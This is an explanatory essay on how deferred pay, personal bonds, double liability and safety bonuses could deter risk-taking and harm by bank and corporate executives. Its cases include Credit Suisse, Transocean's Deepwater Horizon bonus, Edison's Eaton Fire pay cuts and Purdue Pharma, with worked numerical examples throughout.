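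Recovering the money was harder because regulators had limited power to take back pay. The Dodd-Frank Act lets them recover two years' pay from executives responsible for a failure, but only when they use a special procedure for winding up large financial companies. They did not use it here. In June 2023 a Senate committee approved a bill to give them a similar power over executives of failed banks. In January 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, sued 17 of the bank's former officers and directors for damages. To win, it has to prove that they managed the bank badly. A contract could have cancelled unpaid bonuses as soon as the bank failed, without such proof.

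### Would larger stakes or later payment have helped?

The five largest stakes in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample, worth $280 million to $1 billion, belonged to the heads of Bear Stearns, Lehman, Merrill Lynch, Countrywide and Corus. By the end of 2009, all five companies had failed or been sold in distress. Five cases prove little, but stakes this large did not guarantee caution.

Paying executives later looks more promising. Bebchuk and colleagues recommend bonus banks, clawback and tighter limits on selling shares. How well this works depends on what the executive believes. For the earlier example of an executive with $100 million of shares and a strategy that brings in an extra $20 million a year, the table shows the average value of each year's extra money if the executive receives it at once, or only if the bank survives another ten years.

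| Yearly chance of failure, as the executive sees it | Extra money, paid at once | Extra money, paid after ten years | Average yearly loss on the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20m | $7m | $10m |
| 1% | $20m | $18m | $1m |

An executive who sees the true 10% risk takes the gamble if paid immediately but refuses it if paid after ten years. One who believes the risk is 1% takes it either way. A larger stake would not help much, because the second executive would need more than $2 billion in shares, about twice Cayne's stake, to refuse the gamble when paid immediately. Pay cannot deter managers from risks they do not see, so a bank also needs protections that work whatever its managers believe, such as limits on borrowing.

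Staff below the top rarely decide alone whether a bank survives. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no link between the incentives of the four highest-paid executives after the chief executive and how their banks performed. These executives had a median stake of $6 million, much less than their chief executives had.

Lower in the bank's hierarchy, the link between a person's choices and the bank's survival is weaker still. Suppose a manager has $1 million in deferred pay and can earn an extra $100,000 through a trade that raises the bank's chance of failure by 0.01 percentage points. The added risk of losing the deferred pay costs the manager only $100 on average.

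A trigger tied to the manager's own trades would influence that decision much more, but someone would then have to establish who was responsible. In the Credit Suisse case, the Federal Administrative Court noted that neither the finance department nor UBS could show that any of the twelve managers had caused excessive risks through wrongdoing. Article 10a did not require them to show this, which made the cuts easier to defend in the end but gave individual managers little reason to act differently beforehand.

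## Does putting personal wealth at stake make people more careful?

Credit Suisse's managers learned how much they stood to lose only after the bank had collapsed. Someone who posts a personal bond knows beforehand how much they could lose and what would make them lose it. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed a bond of this kind for officials who might take bribes. A new official would pay an entrance fee, receive extra salary roughly equal to the interest on it, and get the fee back as a pension on retiring. An official dismissed for misconduct would lose the fee.

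### How large the bond must be

A bond deters misconduct when its amount multiplied by the chance of detection is at least as large as the gain. Suppose a safety inspector can earn a $20,000 bribe by ignoring a fault, and the employer has a 10% chance of finding out. A $200,000 bond makes the average loss equal to the bribe. If better checks raised the chance to 40%, a $50,000 bond would be enough.

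Few inspectors have $200,000 to pledge. The employer could instead hold back $20,000 of the inspector's pay each year for ten years and hand it over at retirement. Deferred pay is therefore a bond that the employee posts in instalments. The table does not include interest.

| Years worked | Pay held back so far | Largest bribe it deters at a 10% chance of detection | At a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
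| 1 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| 5 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| 10 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

An inspector in the first year has little to lose. A bond paid in full at the start avoids this problem, but it excludes anyone who cannot raise the money.

The bond needed to deter wrongdoing depends on the wrongdoer's gain rather than the harm caused. An executive who pledges $2 million and faces a 10% chance of detection has no financial reason to misbehave for a personal gain of less than $200,000, even if the act would cost other people $500 million. But if the same act would add $20 million to the value of the executive's shares, the bond would have to be $200 million. It would have to be even larger if detection took years, because people give less weight to distant losses.

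### False accusations

An employer who keeps forfeited bonds profits from accusing honest staff. UBS was in a similar position over Credit Suisse's cancelled bonuses.

False accusations also weaken deterrence. Suppose a corrupt inspector has a 10% chance of losing the bond and an honest one has a 2% chance. Taking the bribe raises the risk by only 8 percentage points, so the bond has to be $250,000 instead of $200,000 to deter the same bribe. The honest inspector loses $5,000 on average and will want higher pay. An outsider could hold the money and judge each case, and the forfeited sum could go to someone other than the employer. Even then, an investigator who can trigger forfeiture could demand money not to.

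### Insurance

Insurance can remove the incentive a bond creates. If an insurer repaid 90% of an inspector's forfeited $200,000 bond, the inspector would lose only $20,000, and a 10% chance of detection would deter only bribes of up to $2,000. The bond would still encourage care if the insurer could identify careless customers and charge them more, but an insurer seldom knows more about a manager's conduct than the employer does.

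Companies commonly buy directors' and officers' liability insurance, which pays legal costs and settlements when someone sues the people who run the company. These policies usually exclude proven fraud, but most lawsuits settle before a court decides whether fraud occurred. Directors can therefore face large claims and pay little themselves. A personal bond needs a ban on insurance against losing it, similar to the rule in AIG's plan that cancelled the units of executives who hedged against a fall in the company's debt.

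Bail shows that a third party's money can still have some effect. A defendant can pledge assets to guarantee an appearance in court. *The Bail System* describes how a professional bondsman can post the bond instead. The defendant then has less to lose by fleeing, but the bondsman has a strong reason to find a defendant who does. An insurer would need similar powers to watch or pursue a manager before its money could replace the manager's own.

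### A bond to pay a bank's fines

In October 2014 William Dudley, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed using senior bankers' deferred pay as a performance bond. Dudley (2014) noted in *Enhancing Financial Stability by Improving Culture in the Financial Services Industry* that the largest banks had paid well over $100 billion in fines since 2008. Shareholders bore nearly all of the cost, although they could seldom see misconduct in time to stop it.

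Under his plan, senior managers and other staff who take significant risks would receive part of their pay as debt. None of it would vest for five years, and it would then vest evenly over the next five. After eight years, $400,000 of a $1 million award would still be at risk. If the bank received a large fine, the pool of unvested debt would cover a sizeable part of it and shareholders would pay the rest. The bank would then cut current pay in favour of deferred pay until the pool was full again. Staff who resigned would remain exposed to these losses.

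Dudley wanted the shared penalty to make colleagues watch one another. Suppose 1,000 people each have $2 million in the pool, and a trader's scheme has a 50% chance of leading to a fine that costs the pool $600 million. Each person would lose $600,000 if the fine came, or $300,000 on average. A trader who gains $500,000 would still go ahead, but a colleague who gains nothing has a good reason to stop the scheme.

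The incentive changes once the misconduct has happened. Reporting it makes the fine certain, so a colleague who reports it loses $600,000, compared with an average of $300,000 for staying silent. Silence is cheaper unless reporting cuts the fine by more than half. Dudley wanted regulators to be more lenient with firms that promptly report themselves, but he did not say by how much. His plan also spares shareholders part of each fine, which gives them less reason to press for better controls.

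*An Alternative to Clawbacks* presents broader use of deferred pay, along the lines Dudley set out, as a stronger remedy than clawback.

### A career as a bond

Junior traders have little deferred pay to lose. Dudley proposed putting their future earnings at risk instead, since people with specialised financial skills earn more in finance than elsewhere. A trader who expects to earn $100,000 a year more in finance for 20 years would lose $2 million if shut out of the industry. Dudley suggested a register of why staff had left earlier employers, and an industry-wide ban for anyone convicted of illegal activity.

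Dismissal by one bank is a much weaker threat if another bank will hire the same person. Kecht and Schneider (2026), in *Bankers’ Outside Options and Financial Risk*, used hiring at institutions where US bankers' former colleagues worked to measure how easily the bankers could move. When a borrower's finances deteriorated, the bankers who had arranged the loan became more likely to leave their bank. This effect was 80% to 86% smaller when bankers' outside opportunities were one standard deviation better.

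Banks whose staff had better job opportunities also made more risky loans, and younger bankers accounted for most of the decline in borrower quality. The effect on lending was modest. The same improvement in opportunities raised the growth of lending to less creditworthy borrowers by 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points, no more than 4% of a standard deviation. A boom could increase both hiring and risky lending, but the estimates changed little when Kecht and Schneider controlled for lending at the connected banks.

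### From partnerships to public companies

Many Wall Street bankers once stood to lose far more than their pay because their firms were general partnerships, in which each partner is personally liable for the firm's debts. Until 1970, according to the CFA Institute, member firms of the New York Stock Exchange could not have outside owners. Most of these partnerships became public companies with limited liability over the following decades. The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* notes that Goldman Sachs kept unlimited liability until 1999, and that general partners at Brown Brothers Harriman still have it.

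Suppose a banker has $10 million invested in the firm and $20 million elsewhere. A strategy would bring the banker $3 million, but there is a 20% chance that the firm will fail with enormous debts. As a shareholder, the banker could lose only the $10 million, or $2 million on average, and so would choose the strategy. As a partner, the banker could lose all $30 million, or $6 million on average, and would refuse it.

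Hill and Painter (2010), two law professors, argued for restoring some of this exposure by making the most highly paid bankers personally liable for some of their bank's debts. This could put more of a banker's wealth at risk than other reformers' proposals that bankers hold their shares for longer, since a share can lose only its own value. They pointed to partnerships and to assessable stock, whose holders can be required to pay in more money. In a later book they called the idea "covenant banking", because the bankers would accept the liability by contract. One version would apply to employees earning more than $3 million a year.

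Sean Griffith co-wrote a study of how liability insurance undermines shareholder lawsuits. A covenant would need to address the same problem, because a banker earning $3 million a year could afford a great deal of insurance.

The end of partnerships is weak evidence that limited liability made bankers reckless. Investment banks also grew larger and moved from advising clients towards trading, and either change could have increased risk. Partnerships also didn't always prevent bad lending. *Going for Broke* (De Jong, Kooijmans and Koudijs, 2025) studies Dutch banking partnerships that sold securities backed by risky West Indian plantation mortgages in the 1760s. Securities from banks with strong reputations kept 17.5% more of their value when the market collapsed. The benefit of a good reputation was smaller when the managing partners had married into wealth, perhaps because they depended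 less on future business.

### New England bankers and their wives' property

A change in marriage law provides a better test because it altered what bankers could lose without changing how their banks were organised. Under the old rules, a man's creditors could generally take property his wife had brought to the marriage. New laws in New England protected her property, but only for couples who married afterwards. If two bankers' households each had $100,000, including $40,000 from the wife, the banker who married before the new law could lose all $100,000, while the one who married after it could lose only $60,000.

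In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) compared banks run by the two groups between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a law was passed borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more loans that were risky or fraudulent. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

Managers who married later were probably younger, and inexperience might explain some of the difference. But the differences were greatest where the laws had protected the most wealth, which age alone would not explain. The study is strong evidence that personal liability affects how bank managers behave. These managers could also easily understand the cost of failure, since it was their family's property.

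### Bankers who guaranteed their own deals

The Nederlandsche Handel-Maatschappij, a forerunner of ABN AMRO, linked its senior bankers' personal losses to particular decisions. The bank promised companies that it would buy any of their new shares or bonds that investors did not want, and the bankers personally guaranteed part of each promise. In 1918 the bank's secretary, whose basic salary was 8,000 guilders, spent 5,000 on a single failed issue.

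*Bankers' Skin-in-the-game and Bank Risk-Taking* (Mulder and Koudijs, 2024) studies 241 issues that the bank led between 1919 and 1930. The bankers' guarantees rose in steps as the bank's own commitment grew, so bankers could have quite different personal stakes in two issues of similar size. The table compares issues on either side of a step.

| Average | Below a step | Above a step |
|---|---|---|
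| Amount guaranteed by the bank | 951,000 guilders | 1,024,000 guilders |
| Amount guaranteed by each banker | 17,700 guilders | 22,400 guilders |
| Share of issues that succeeded | 51% | 68% |

A banker's guarantee that was 8,000 guilders larger, the difference between the median and the 75th percentile, was associated with investors' orders that were 23 percentage points higher relative to the amount on offer. Mulder and Koudijs conclude that the guarantees made bankers choose better issues. Their evidence that the issuing companies were safer is weaker. Companies with larger guarantees were somewhat older, but their debts and reserves did not differ significantly from those of other companies.

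The economic historian Eric Hilt suggests in *Comments on Koudijs and Mulder* that bankers may instead have accepted more liability for issues that were already well priced. The steps reduce this problem, since bankers who followed the rule could not choose their guarantees freely. But Mulder and Koudijs inferred the rule from the data, and Hilt found it less clear at some sizes than at others. Richardson, in *Bankers’ Skin-in-the-game and Bank Risk-taking*, asked for a clearer definition of improvement and an analysis of prices and returns, since an issue can sell well because it is cheap, not only because it is sound.

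Hilt also compares the guarantees with the arrangement at J.P. Morgan, a partnership whose partners shared any loss on unsold securities. With 20 equal partners, each would bear a twentieth of the loss, no matter who had arranged the deal. The Dutch guarantees probably had a stronger and more immediate effect because each banker was personally responsible for a fixed amount.

### Double liability

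For more than a century, most US bank shareholders could lose more than they had invested. Under double liability, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 might have to pay up to another $100 if the bank failed. Senator Sherman, an architect of the national banking system, said the rule was meant to keep shareholders and directors out of "hazardous operations".

Suppose the shares in the running example have a face value of 20. Double liability would make the shareholders pay 20 if the risky project failed, so their average payoff from it would fall from 30 to 20, the same as from the safe project.

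*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) studied about 4,200 state-regulated banks during the Great Depression. It matched six states with only ordinary limited liability to neighbouring states with double liability, and compared banks of similar size in the same Federal Reserve district. It counted a bank as distressed if it closed permanently or temporarily, sold itself to another bank, or had to raise new capital to cover losses.

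The distress rate was 29% higher among banks with limited liability than among those with double liability. If 30 of 100 double-liability banks became distressed, about 39 of 100 limited-liability banks would. Limited-liability banks were also 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over.

Creditors received the extra payment only after a bank had failed, so the payment could not keep the bank solvent. The difference therefore probably came from how the banks behaved. Using national banks, which had double liability everywhere, to control for local conditions did not change the result. The banks with limited liability had not borrowed more or held less cash in 1928, so Aldunate and colleagues suspect that these banks had made riskier loans or gambled after their first losses.

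The rule covered all shareholders, including the people making decisions, because directors had to own shares and bank managers typically held many. Aldunate and colleagues infer that exposing today's bankers to larger losses would also make banks safer. This seems reasonable for a small bank whose managers own much of it, but less certain for a trader at a large bank, whose choices have little effect on whether the bank survives.

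### When liability did not help

Earlier studies of double liability had mixed results. Grossman found that US states with limited liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer during crises, including in 1930. Mitchener found no significant link in county data for 1929 to 1933. Calomiris and Wilson found that, among about 40 New York banks, those with limited liability had less volatile assets. Aldunate and colleagues matched individual banks, which is a better way to separate the effect of liability from local conditions, but their result may not hold in other places and periods.

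Double liability also failed to prevent runs. More than a third of US commercial banks disappeared during the Depression, although most had been subject to the rule. Shareholders paid only after a bank had failed, and often late because they had to sell other assets first, so worried depositors were still better off withdrawing their money immediately.

The promise of payment may even have made depositors less watchful. Anderson, Barth and Choi found that depositors withdrew more from banks with limited liability, and interpreted this as closer monitoring. Aldunate and colleagues attribute the withdrawals to those banks' poorer health. Either could explain the withdrawals, but the higher failure rate of the limited-liability banks favours the poorer-health explanation.

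Heavy liability may also drive away wealthy owners, who have more to lose from an extra charge, so shares could end up with people who cannot pay. Martin Van Buren worried about the "low character" of such shareholders when he was governor of New York. Most historical studies have not found that shares shifted in this way. But ownership did become more widely spread, and Wilson and Kane (1996) argue in *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders* that this made double liability less effective, since a small shareholder has little influence over a large bank.

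Lawmakers abolished double liability soon after 1933, when the federal government began to insure deposits. Many shareholders had received demands for money just as they were losing it elsewhere, and many had played no part in running the failed banks. A bond posted only by decision-makers would spare those uninvolved shareholders, but it would raise much less money for the people who suffered the losses.

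## Can pay deter harm that falls on outsiders?

Lenders can charge a company in advance for the risk that it will fail, but people hurt by a refinery explosion or a wildfire cannot. Inside debt ties managers' pay to what the company's creditors recover, so it protects outsiders only to the extent that harming them also costs the creditors money.

Suppose the risky project in the running example can also cause an accident. In the bad outcome, the company's assets sell for 40, and it owes 80 to its lenders and 1,000 to people it has injured. If these claims rank equally, each claimant recovers about 3.7% of what they are owed (40 out of 1,080). The lenders' recovery falls from 40 to about 3. If the harm is 10,000, it falls to about 0.3.

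A manager who owns 1% of the debt loses 0.40 in the bad outcome if the accident hurts nobody, 0.77 if it causes harm of 1,000, and 0.80 if it causes harm of 10,000. The loss nearly doubles with the first 1,000 of harm but hardly rises after that, because the company owes the manager only 0.80. The manager and the company are both judgment-proof, and the victims of the smaller accident recover 37 of the 1,000 they lost.

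### How much a manager would spend on safety

Suppose instead that the company's business is worth 100 and its only risk is a 1% chance of an accident that would leave it with assets of 40. Safety equipment would remove the risk. The manager owns 1% of the shares and 1% of the debt, which is Jensen and Meckling's balance, and so bears 1% of the equipment's cost.

| Harm to outsiders | Most the manager would have the company spend | What prevention is worth to everyone, victims included |
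|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 10.60 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 100.60 |

The manager spends the right amount on the equipment when an accident can hurt only shareholders and lenders, but far too little when it can hurt outsiders. A bigger stake would not help, because someone who owned all the shares and all the debt would bear the whole cost of the equipment as well as the whole loss to shareholders and lenders, and would therefore spend the same amount.

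A bond pledged from the manager's personal wealth outside the company would help. To make the manager willing to spend 10.60 on safety, the bond would have to be about 9.6, which is 1% of the harm the company could not pay for and nearly ten times the manager's holdings in the company. A manager who owned only 0.1% of the company would need a bond of just 0.96, because this manager saves less by skimping on safety. Cutting managers' share of the gains can therefore partly replace a bond, although it also gives them less reason to work hard.

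In the last row, preventing the accident is worth more than the whole company. If no equipment could prevent it, closing the company would leave people better off overall, but the manager's pay would give them no incentive to close it.

### Delaying pay and shrinking the business

*Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) works out the best contract for a manager who cannot pay for the damage an accident does. In the model, somebody else, such as a financier, an insurer or society at large, bears the cost and cannot see how careful the manager is. Accidents happen at random, and carelessness makes them more frequent. Careful managers have accidents too, so firing the manager after every accident would be wasteful.

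Suppose carelessness saves the manager trouble worth $100,000 a year and raises the yearly chance of an accident from 5% to 15%. To deter carelessness, the contract must make an accident cost the manager at least $1 million, because a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing $1 million just cancels the gain. A manager with no savings can lose only pay that has been promised but not yet delivered, so the contract must always keep at least $1 million of such pay at stake.

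The contract pays the manager nothing at first, and the amount it promises grows as long as no accident happens. Once the manager has enough to lose, the business may expand, but the manager receives money only after a longer period without accidents. An accident cuts the promised amount and stops any payments. If less than $1 million is then left, the threat of losing it is too small to deter carelessness at the current size, so the contract requires the business to shrink, which reduces what the manager gains from being careless. With $600,000 left, the business shrinks to 60% of its size, and carelessness then saves the manager only $60,000 a year.

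Suppose an accident cuts a manager's promised pay from $2 million to $1 million. The promise then grows by 10% a year to make up for the delay, plus $50,000 a year for the risk of another accident. The table ignores any expansion of the business.

| Years until the second accident | Promised pay just before it | Promised pay just after it | Size at which the business may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
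| 1 | $1.16m | $0.16m | 16% |
| 3 | $1.52m | $0.52m | 52% |
| 5 | $1.97m | $0.97m | 97% |

The contract becomes expensive when accidents are very rare. If carelessness raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.3% and saved the manager $100,000 a year, each disaster would have to cost the manager $50 million to offset that gain, which is more than most companies promise a manager.

Whoever writes the contract must also care about the damage. A company's board has little reason to shrink the business to protect victims whom the company could never fully compensate. A regulator does, and Biais and colleagues note that an authority could bar a company from operating at full scale after a series of losses. Unlike pay alone, this protects outsiders even if the manager remains careless, because a smaller business can do less harm.

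An insurer is another candidate, since it would have to pay claims that exceed the company's assets. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers can reduce the harm that judgment-proof firms cause. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, expects the approach to suit catastrophes that hit bystanders rather than customers. As with insurance against losing a personal bond, the approach works only if the insurer can tell careful policyholders from careless ones.

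### Stock options and product recalls

The studies of inside debt measured risk to investors, but research on stock options has come closer to measuring risk to the public. In *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015), Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame examined product recalls. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, their sample came from two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely. They measured options as a share of each chief executive's total pay, averaged over two years.

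Companies whose chief executives received a larger share of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall, and had more recalls. An article quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016) reports that raising options from 25% to 75% of pay was associated with a 35% higher probability of a recall. For example, if 20 in 100 companies had a recall at the lower share, about 27 would at the higher one. The link was weaker for founders and for chief executives who had served longer, according to a summary by NC State.

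Boards often grant options because they think chief executives are too cautious, as Gilroy (2015) explains in the university's announcement of the study. The recall results are what one would expect from convex pay, but they could also arise because companies with ambitious new products both grant more options and have more recalls. Recall counts also leave out defects that companies hide. The study did not test whether shares or inside debt would have worked better, so it supports giving chief executives fewer options more clearly than it supports any replacement.

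### Transocean's safety bonus

Many companies in dangerous industries try to reward safety directly. Transocean, an offshore drilling contractor, owned the Deepwater Horizon, the rig whose explosion in April 2010 caused BP's Gulf of Mexico oil spill. The explosion killed eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees. *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (Barr, 2011) reports that in April 2011 the company told shareholders that 2010 had been its "best year in safety performance".

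The US markets regulator asked for a fuller basis for this statement, including how the company calculated its safety figures (Transocean (2011) reproduces the request in its reply). The answer, in Transocean's *Form 10-K/A*, shows how a formula could reach such a result. Safety determined a quarter of each executive's bonus, split equally between two measures:

- The recordable incident rate is the number of injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid for every 200,000 hours worked. It fell from 0.77 in 2009 to 0.74 in 2010.
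- The potential severity rate adds up points for how bad each incident could have been, again for every 200,000 hours. It fell from 41.5 to 35.4.

Transocean's staff worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so the incident rate corresponds to about 150 cases. The rate counts a death and a cut that needs stitches as one case each. The severity rate was meant to correct this, but its scale ran only from 1 point for minor first aid to 30 for a fatality. It had no higher score for an event that could kill a whole crew or pollute a coast. At 30 points each, the nine deaths would make up 270 of the year's 7,133 points. The managers responsible for a rig assigned the points, subject to company review.

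On these figures, the formula set the safety part of the bonus at 115% of its target. The pay committee reduced it to 67.4% by paying nothing for the incident rate, as the chief executive, Steven Newman, had recommended. This cut an executive's bonus by about 12% of the total target, or about $107,000 for Newman, whose salary and target bonus were both $900,000. In February 2011 the committee raised his salary by $200,000.

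Poor cash flow cost the executives much more, because half of the bonus depended on it and that half paid nothing. The committee also used its discretion unevenly. It had cancelled the executives' entire bonuses after four deaths in 2009. After public criticism, the executives said they would give their 2010 safety bonuses to the victims' families, as Dittrick reported in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*. The gift was about $250,000, according to SkyTruth's *Transocean Donates Bonuses to Victim’s Families* (2011).

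### Why injury rates miss disasters

Companies use injury rates because disasters are too rare to measure year by year. Suppose a company has 120 rigs, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a blowout in a year if the company is careful and a 1 in 500 chance if it is careless. The company would get through a year without a blowout 89% of the time if it were careful and 79% of the time if it were careless. A yearly bonus for avoiding blowouts would therefore reward it in most years either way.

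Injuries happen often enough to show a trend, but they mostly come from different hazards than catastrophes do. Handrails and hard hats reduce falls and head injuries but don't control the pressure in a well. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, an independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had relied on injury rates to judge the safety of its refining processes, and that this had kept the company from seeing the danger. Five years later, Transocean made the same mistake in its pay formula.

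A bonus could instead reward the work that prevents disasters, such as inspections and repairs. In *Travis Kavulla Opening Statement to California Public Utilities Commission on PG&E*, Kavulla warned that such work is hard to measure directly and that measuring it could turn safety into a checklist. If a company pays for the number of inspections, employees may rush them.

### Boeing after the 737 MAX

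Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The company removed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. It disclosed the next month that he would receive no severance pay or 2019 bonus and would forfeit share awards worth about $14.6 million. He was still entitled to about $62 million in pension and share awards. Like Tony Hayward's pension at BP, this money was safe because the company survived.

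Boeing changed its bonus formula in 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In its airliner division, the new formula based 60% of the annual bonus score on safety and quality measures, while the old one had based 75% on financial results. The change gives staff less reason to rush unfinished aircraft out of the factory. Its effect on the risk of a crash depends on whether the measures track the faults that cause crashes, and Transocean's experience shows that safety measures can easily fail to do this.

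### California's wildfire law

California went further than most governments by including executives' pay in safety law. A 2019 state law limits what utilities must pay for fires their equipment starts. Governor Gavin Newsom promoted it partly by saying it would tie executives' pay to safety, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax.

The law, as published by FindLaw, requires a utility that wants a yearly safety certificate to have an approved pay structure for its executives. A significant part of their pay must depend on long-term performance, and the company must hold it back for at least three years. The law also allows, but does not require, the structure to deny executives all incentive pay if the utility causes a catastrophic wildfire that kills someone. The regulator does not set or approve the salaries themselves (Energy Safety, 2023).

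Utilities have a strong reason to want the certificate, because when the state reviews their conduct, it presumes that certificate holders acted reasonably. That benefit goes mainly to the company and its shareholders. It gives executives a reason to get a pay plan approved, but not to adopt the harshest one.

The law's first large test was the Eaton Fire of January 2025, which killed 19 people near Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *Edison Slashing Top Executive Bonuses After Deadly LA Fire* (2026) reported that the fire damaged or destroyed more than 10,000 structures, and that the utility's parent company, Edison International, accepted that its equipment might have started it.

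Edison International's *2026 Proxy Statement* reports that, under its bonus formula, the parent company scored 75 on safety and resilience goals in the year of the Eaton Fire, against a target of 50. One goal was to keep the number of reportable fires started by its equipment in high-risk areas to 37, and the count of 29 earned the maximum score. That measure gives the same weight to a fire that burns one pole and a fire that destroys a town. The company also recorded no serious injuries to the public from system failure, but investigators had not yet determined the cause of the Eaton Fire. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for harms that take years to appear.

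Edison had steadily increased the weight of safety goals, from 10% of the bonus in 2018 to at least 50% since 2021. This raised executives' pay in 2025, because the safety goals scored 150% of target and the other goals 130%. The total score was 140%, and would have been 132% with the 2018 weights.

The directors then used their discretion to cut the bonuses of three of the named executives by about 40%.

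| Chief executive Pedro Pizarro, 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Bonus under the formula | $2.68m |
| Bonus after the cut | $1.61m |
| Target for long-term share awards | $9.66m |
| Total pay, as reported to shareholders | $16.6m |

Even after the cut, Pizarro received 84% of his target bonus. His total pay was 20% higher than in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison executive pay soars despite devastating Eaton fire*. The directors said the cut did not reflect the executives' performance and that they expected the utility could show it had acted reasonably. Pasadena Now reported that six executives together lost about $2 million, and that this was the second time Edison had cut pay over a wildfire. Some executives lost their whole bonus after the 2018 Woolsey fire.

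The directors also pointed out that the share awards these executives held on the day of the fire had since lost nearly 40% of their value. That loss may well have exceeded the bonus cut. But the share price reflects only the part of a fire's damage that shareholders expect to pay for, and the 2019 law reduces that part. The law, which also lets directors cancel executives' incentive pay, has therefore weakened the deterrent that their shares provide.

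The size of the penalty could determine whether it deters. Suppose a chief executive could earn an extra $200,000 by cutting inspections, which would raise the yearly chance of a deadly fire from 2% to 4%. A penalty the size of Pizarro's, $1.07 million, would add about $21,000 to the executive's average yearly loss, so cutting inspections would still be profitable. Losing a whole year's bonus and share awards, about $12.3 million in Pizarro's case, would add about $247,000, so the executive would keep the inspections. The larger penalty would deter only if the executive expected the directors to impose it in full, and California leaves that choice to them.

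## Can pay deter harm that comes late or cannot be traced?

A wildfire does its damage within days, but investigators may need more than a year to determine what started it. Other harms take decades to appear, and by then nobody may be able to tell whose decision caused them. Delay and doubt about the cause both increase the amount a manager must stand to lose to be deterred from a dangerous choice.

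### Adding time and doubt to the calculation

The calculation for the safety inspector's bond involved only the gain and the chance of detection. For slow harms, it also has to allow for the wait. Suppose a choice gains the manager G today and raises the chance of a disaster by p. If the disaster happens, there is a chance a that someone traces it to the choice, which takes T years. The manager discounts future money at a yearly rate r. The choice stops paying when the forfeitable sum F is at least:

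F = G(1 + r)^T / (pa)

The choice costs the manager paF on average, but only after T years. To deter the choice, the present value of that loss, paF/(1 + r)^T, has to match the gain.

The table compares forfeiture after a disaster with forfeiture after a near miss, an incident that could easily have become a disaster. It uses a discount rate of 10%.

| | Forfeiture after a disaster | Forfeiture after a near miss |
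|---|---|---|
| Manager's gain today | $1 million | $1 million |
| Added chance of the event | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that someone traces it to the choice | 50% | 90% |
| Years until then | 10 | 2 |
| Sum the manager must stand to lose | $519 million | $6.7 million |

Most of the difference comes from how rare disasters are. The choice adds 20 times as much to the chance of a near miss as to the chance of a disaster. The better tracing and the shorter wait each roughly halve the sum.

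Interest on deferred pay offsets the discounting if the manager forfeits the interest too. An account would need $200 million today to reach $519 million in ten years at 10% annual interest, or $318 million at 5%. Interest therefore reduces the deferred pay needed in the near-miss case, but the disaster case remains impractical because even $200 million is far more than most managers will ever be owed.

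Near-miss triggers cost careful managers more, because near misses also happen to careful people. Suppose a careful manager has a 10% chance of a near miss and a careless one has a 30% chance. The careful manager then has a 9% chance of losing $6.7 million. That expected loss is worth about $500,000 today, and the manager will want that much extra pay.

### Asbestos and opioids

Asbestos diseases usually appear decades after exposure. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the asbestos company Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, a larger producer, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Lawsuits brought the letter to light in 1977, after Simpson had died. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and since the mid-1990s its trust for victims has paid less than a tenth of the assessed value of their claims. With a 40-year wait, the sum in the disaster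 case above would be about $9 billion.

Many victims had also worked with several companies' products and could not prove whose fibres had made them ill. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes how US courts relaxed the usual rules of proof so that these people could recover damages at all. For DES, a pregnancy drug that harmed some daughters of women who took it, courts let victims claim from manufacturers according to market share. A company with 30% of sales could owe 30% of the damages even if nobody knew which pills it had made.

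Rules like these make a company more likely to pay, but they do not reach managers who have retired or died. A pay scheme could copy them by taking deferred pay from everyone who held a senior post in the relevant years, much as Dudley's performance bond would. It would also take money from people who had opposed the decision.

Companies can also make harm harder to trace. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how to release a powerful AI model. If customers use the model through the developer's own service, the developer can log what they do, but if it publishes the model for anyone to run, victims of a cyberattack will struggle to prove that the attacker used it. Requiring proof therefore gives developers a reason to choose the riskier release. If the chance of tracing fell from 90% to 10%, the sum needed to deter a manager would be nine times as large.

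The Sackler family, which owned Purdue Pharma, took money out of the company while evidence of harm from its opioid painkiller OxyContin was still building. Purdue began selling the drug in 1996. In 2007 an affiliated company and three executives pleaded guilty over misleading claims about it, and the executives paid $34.5 million between them. Over the next decade the family withdrew about $11 billion, roughly three-quarters of Purdue's assets, according to the US Supreme Court in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024). The family had left the board by the time Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019.

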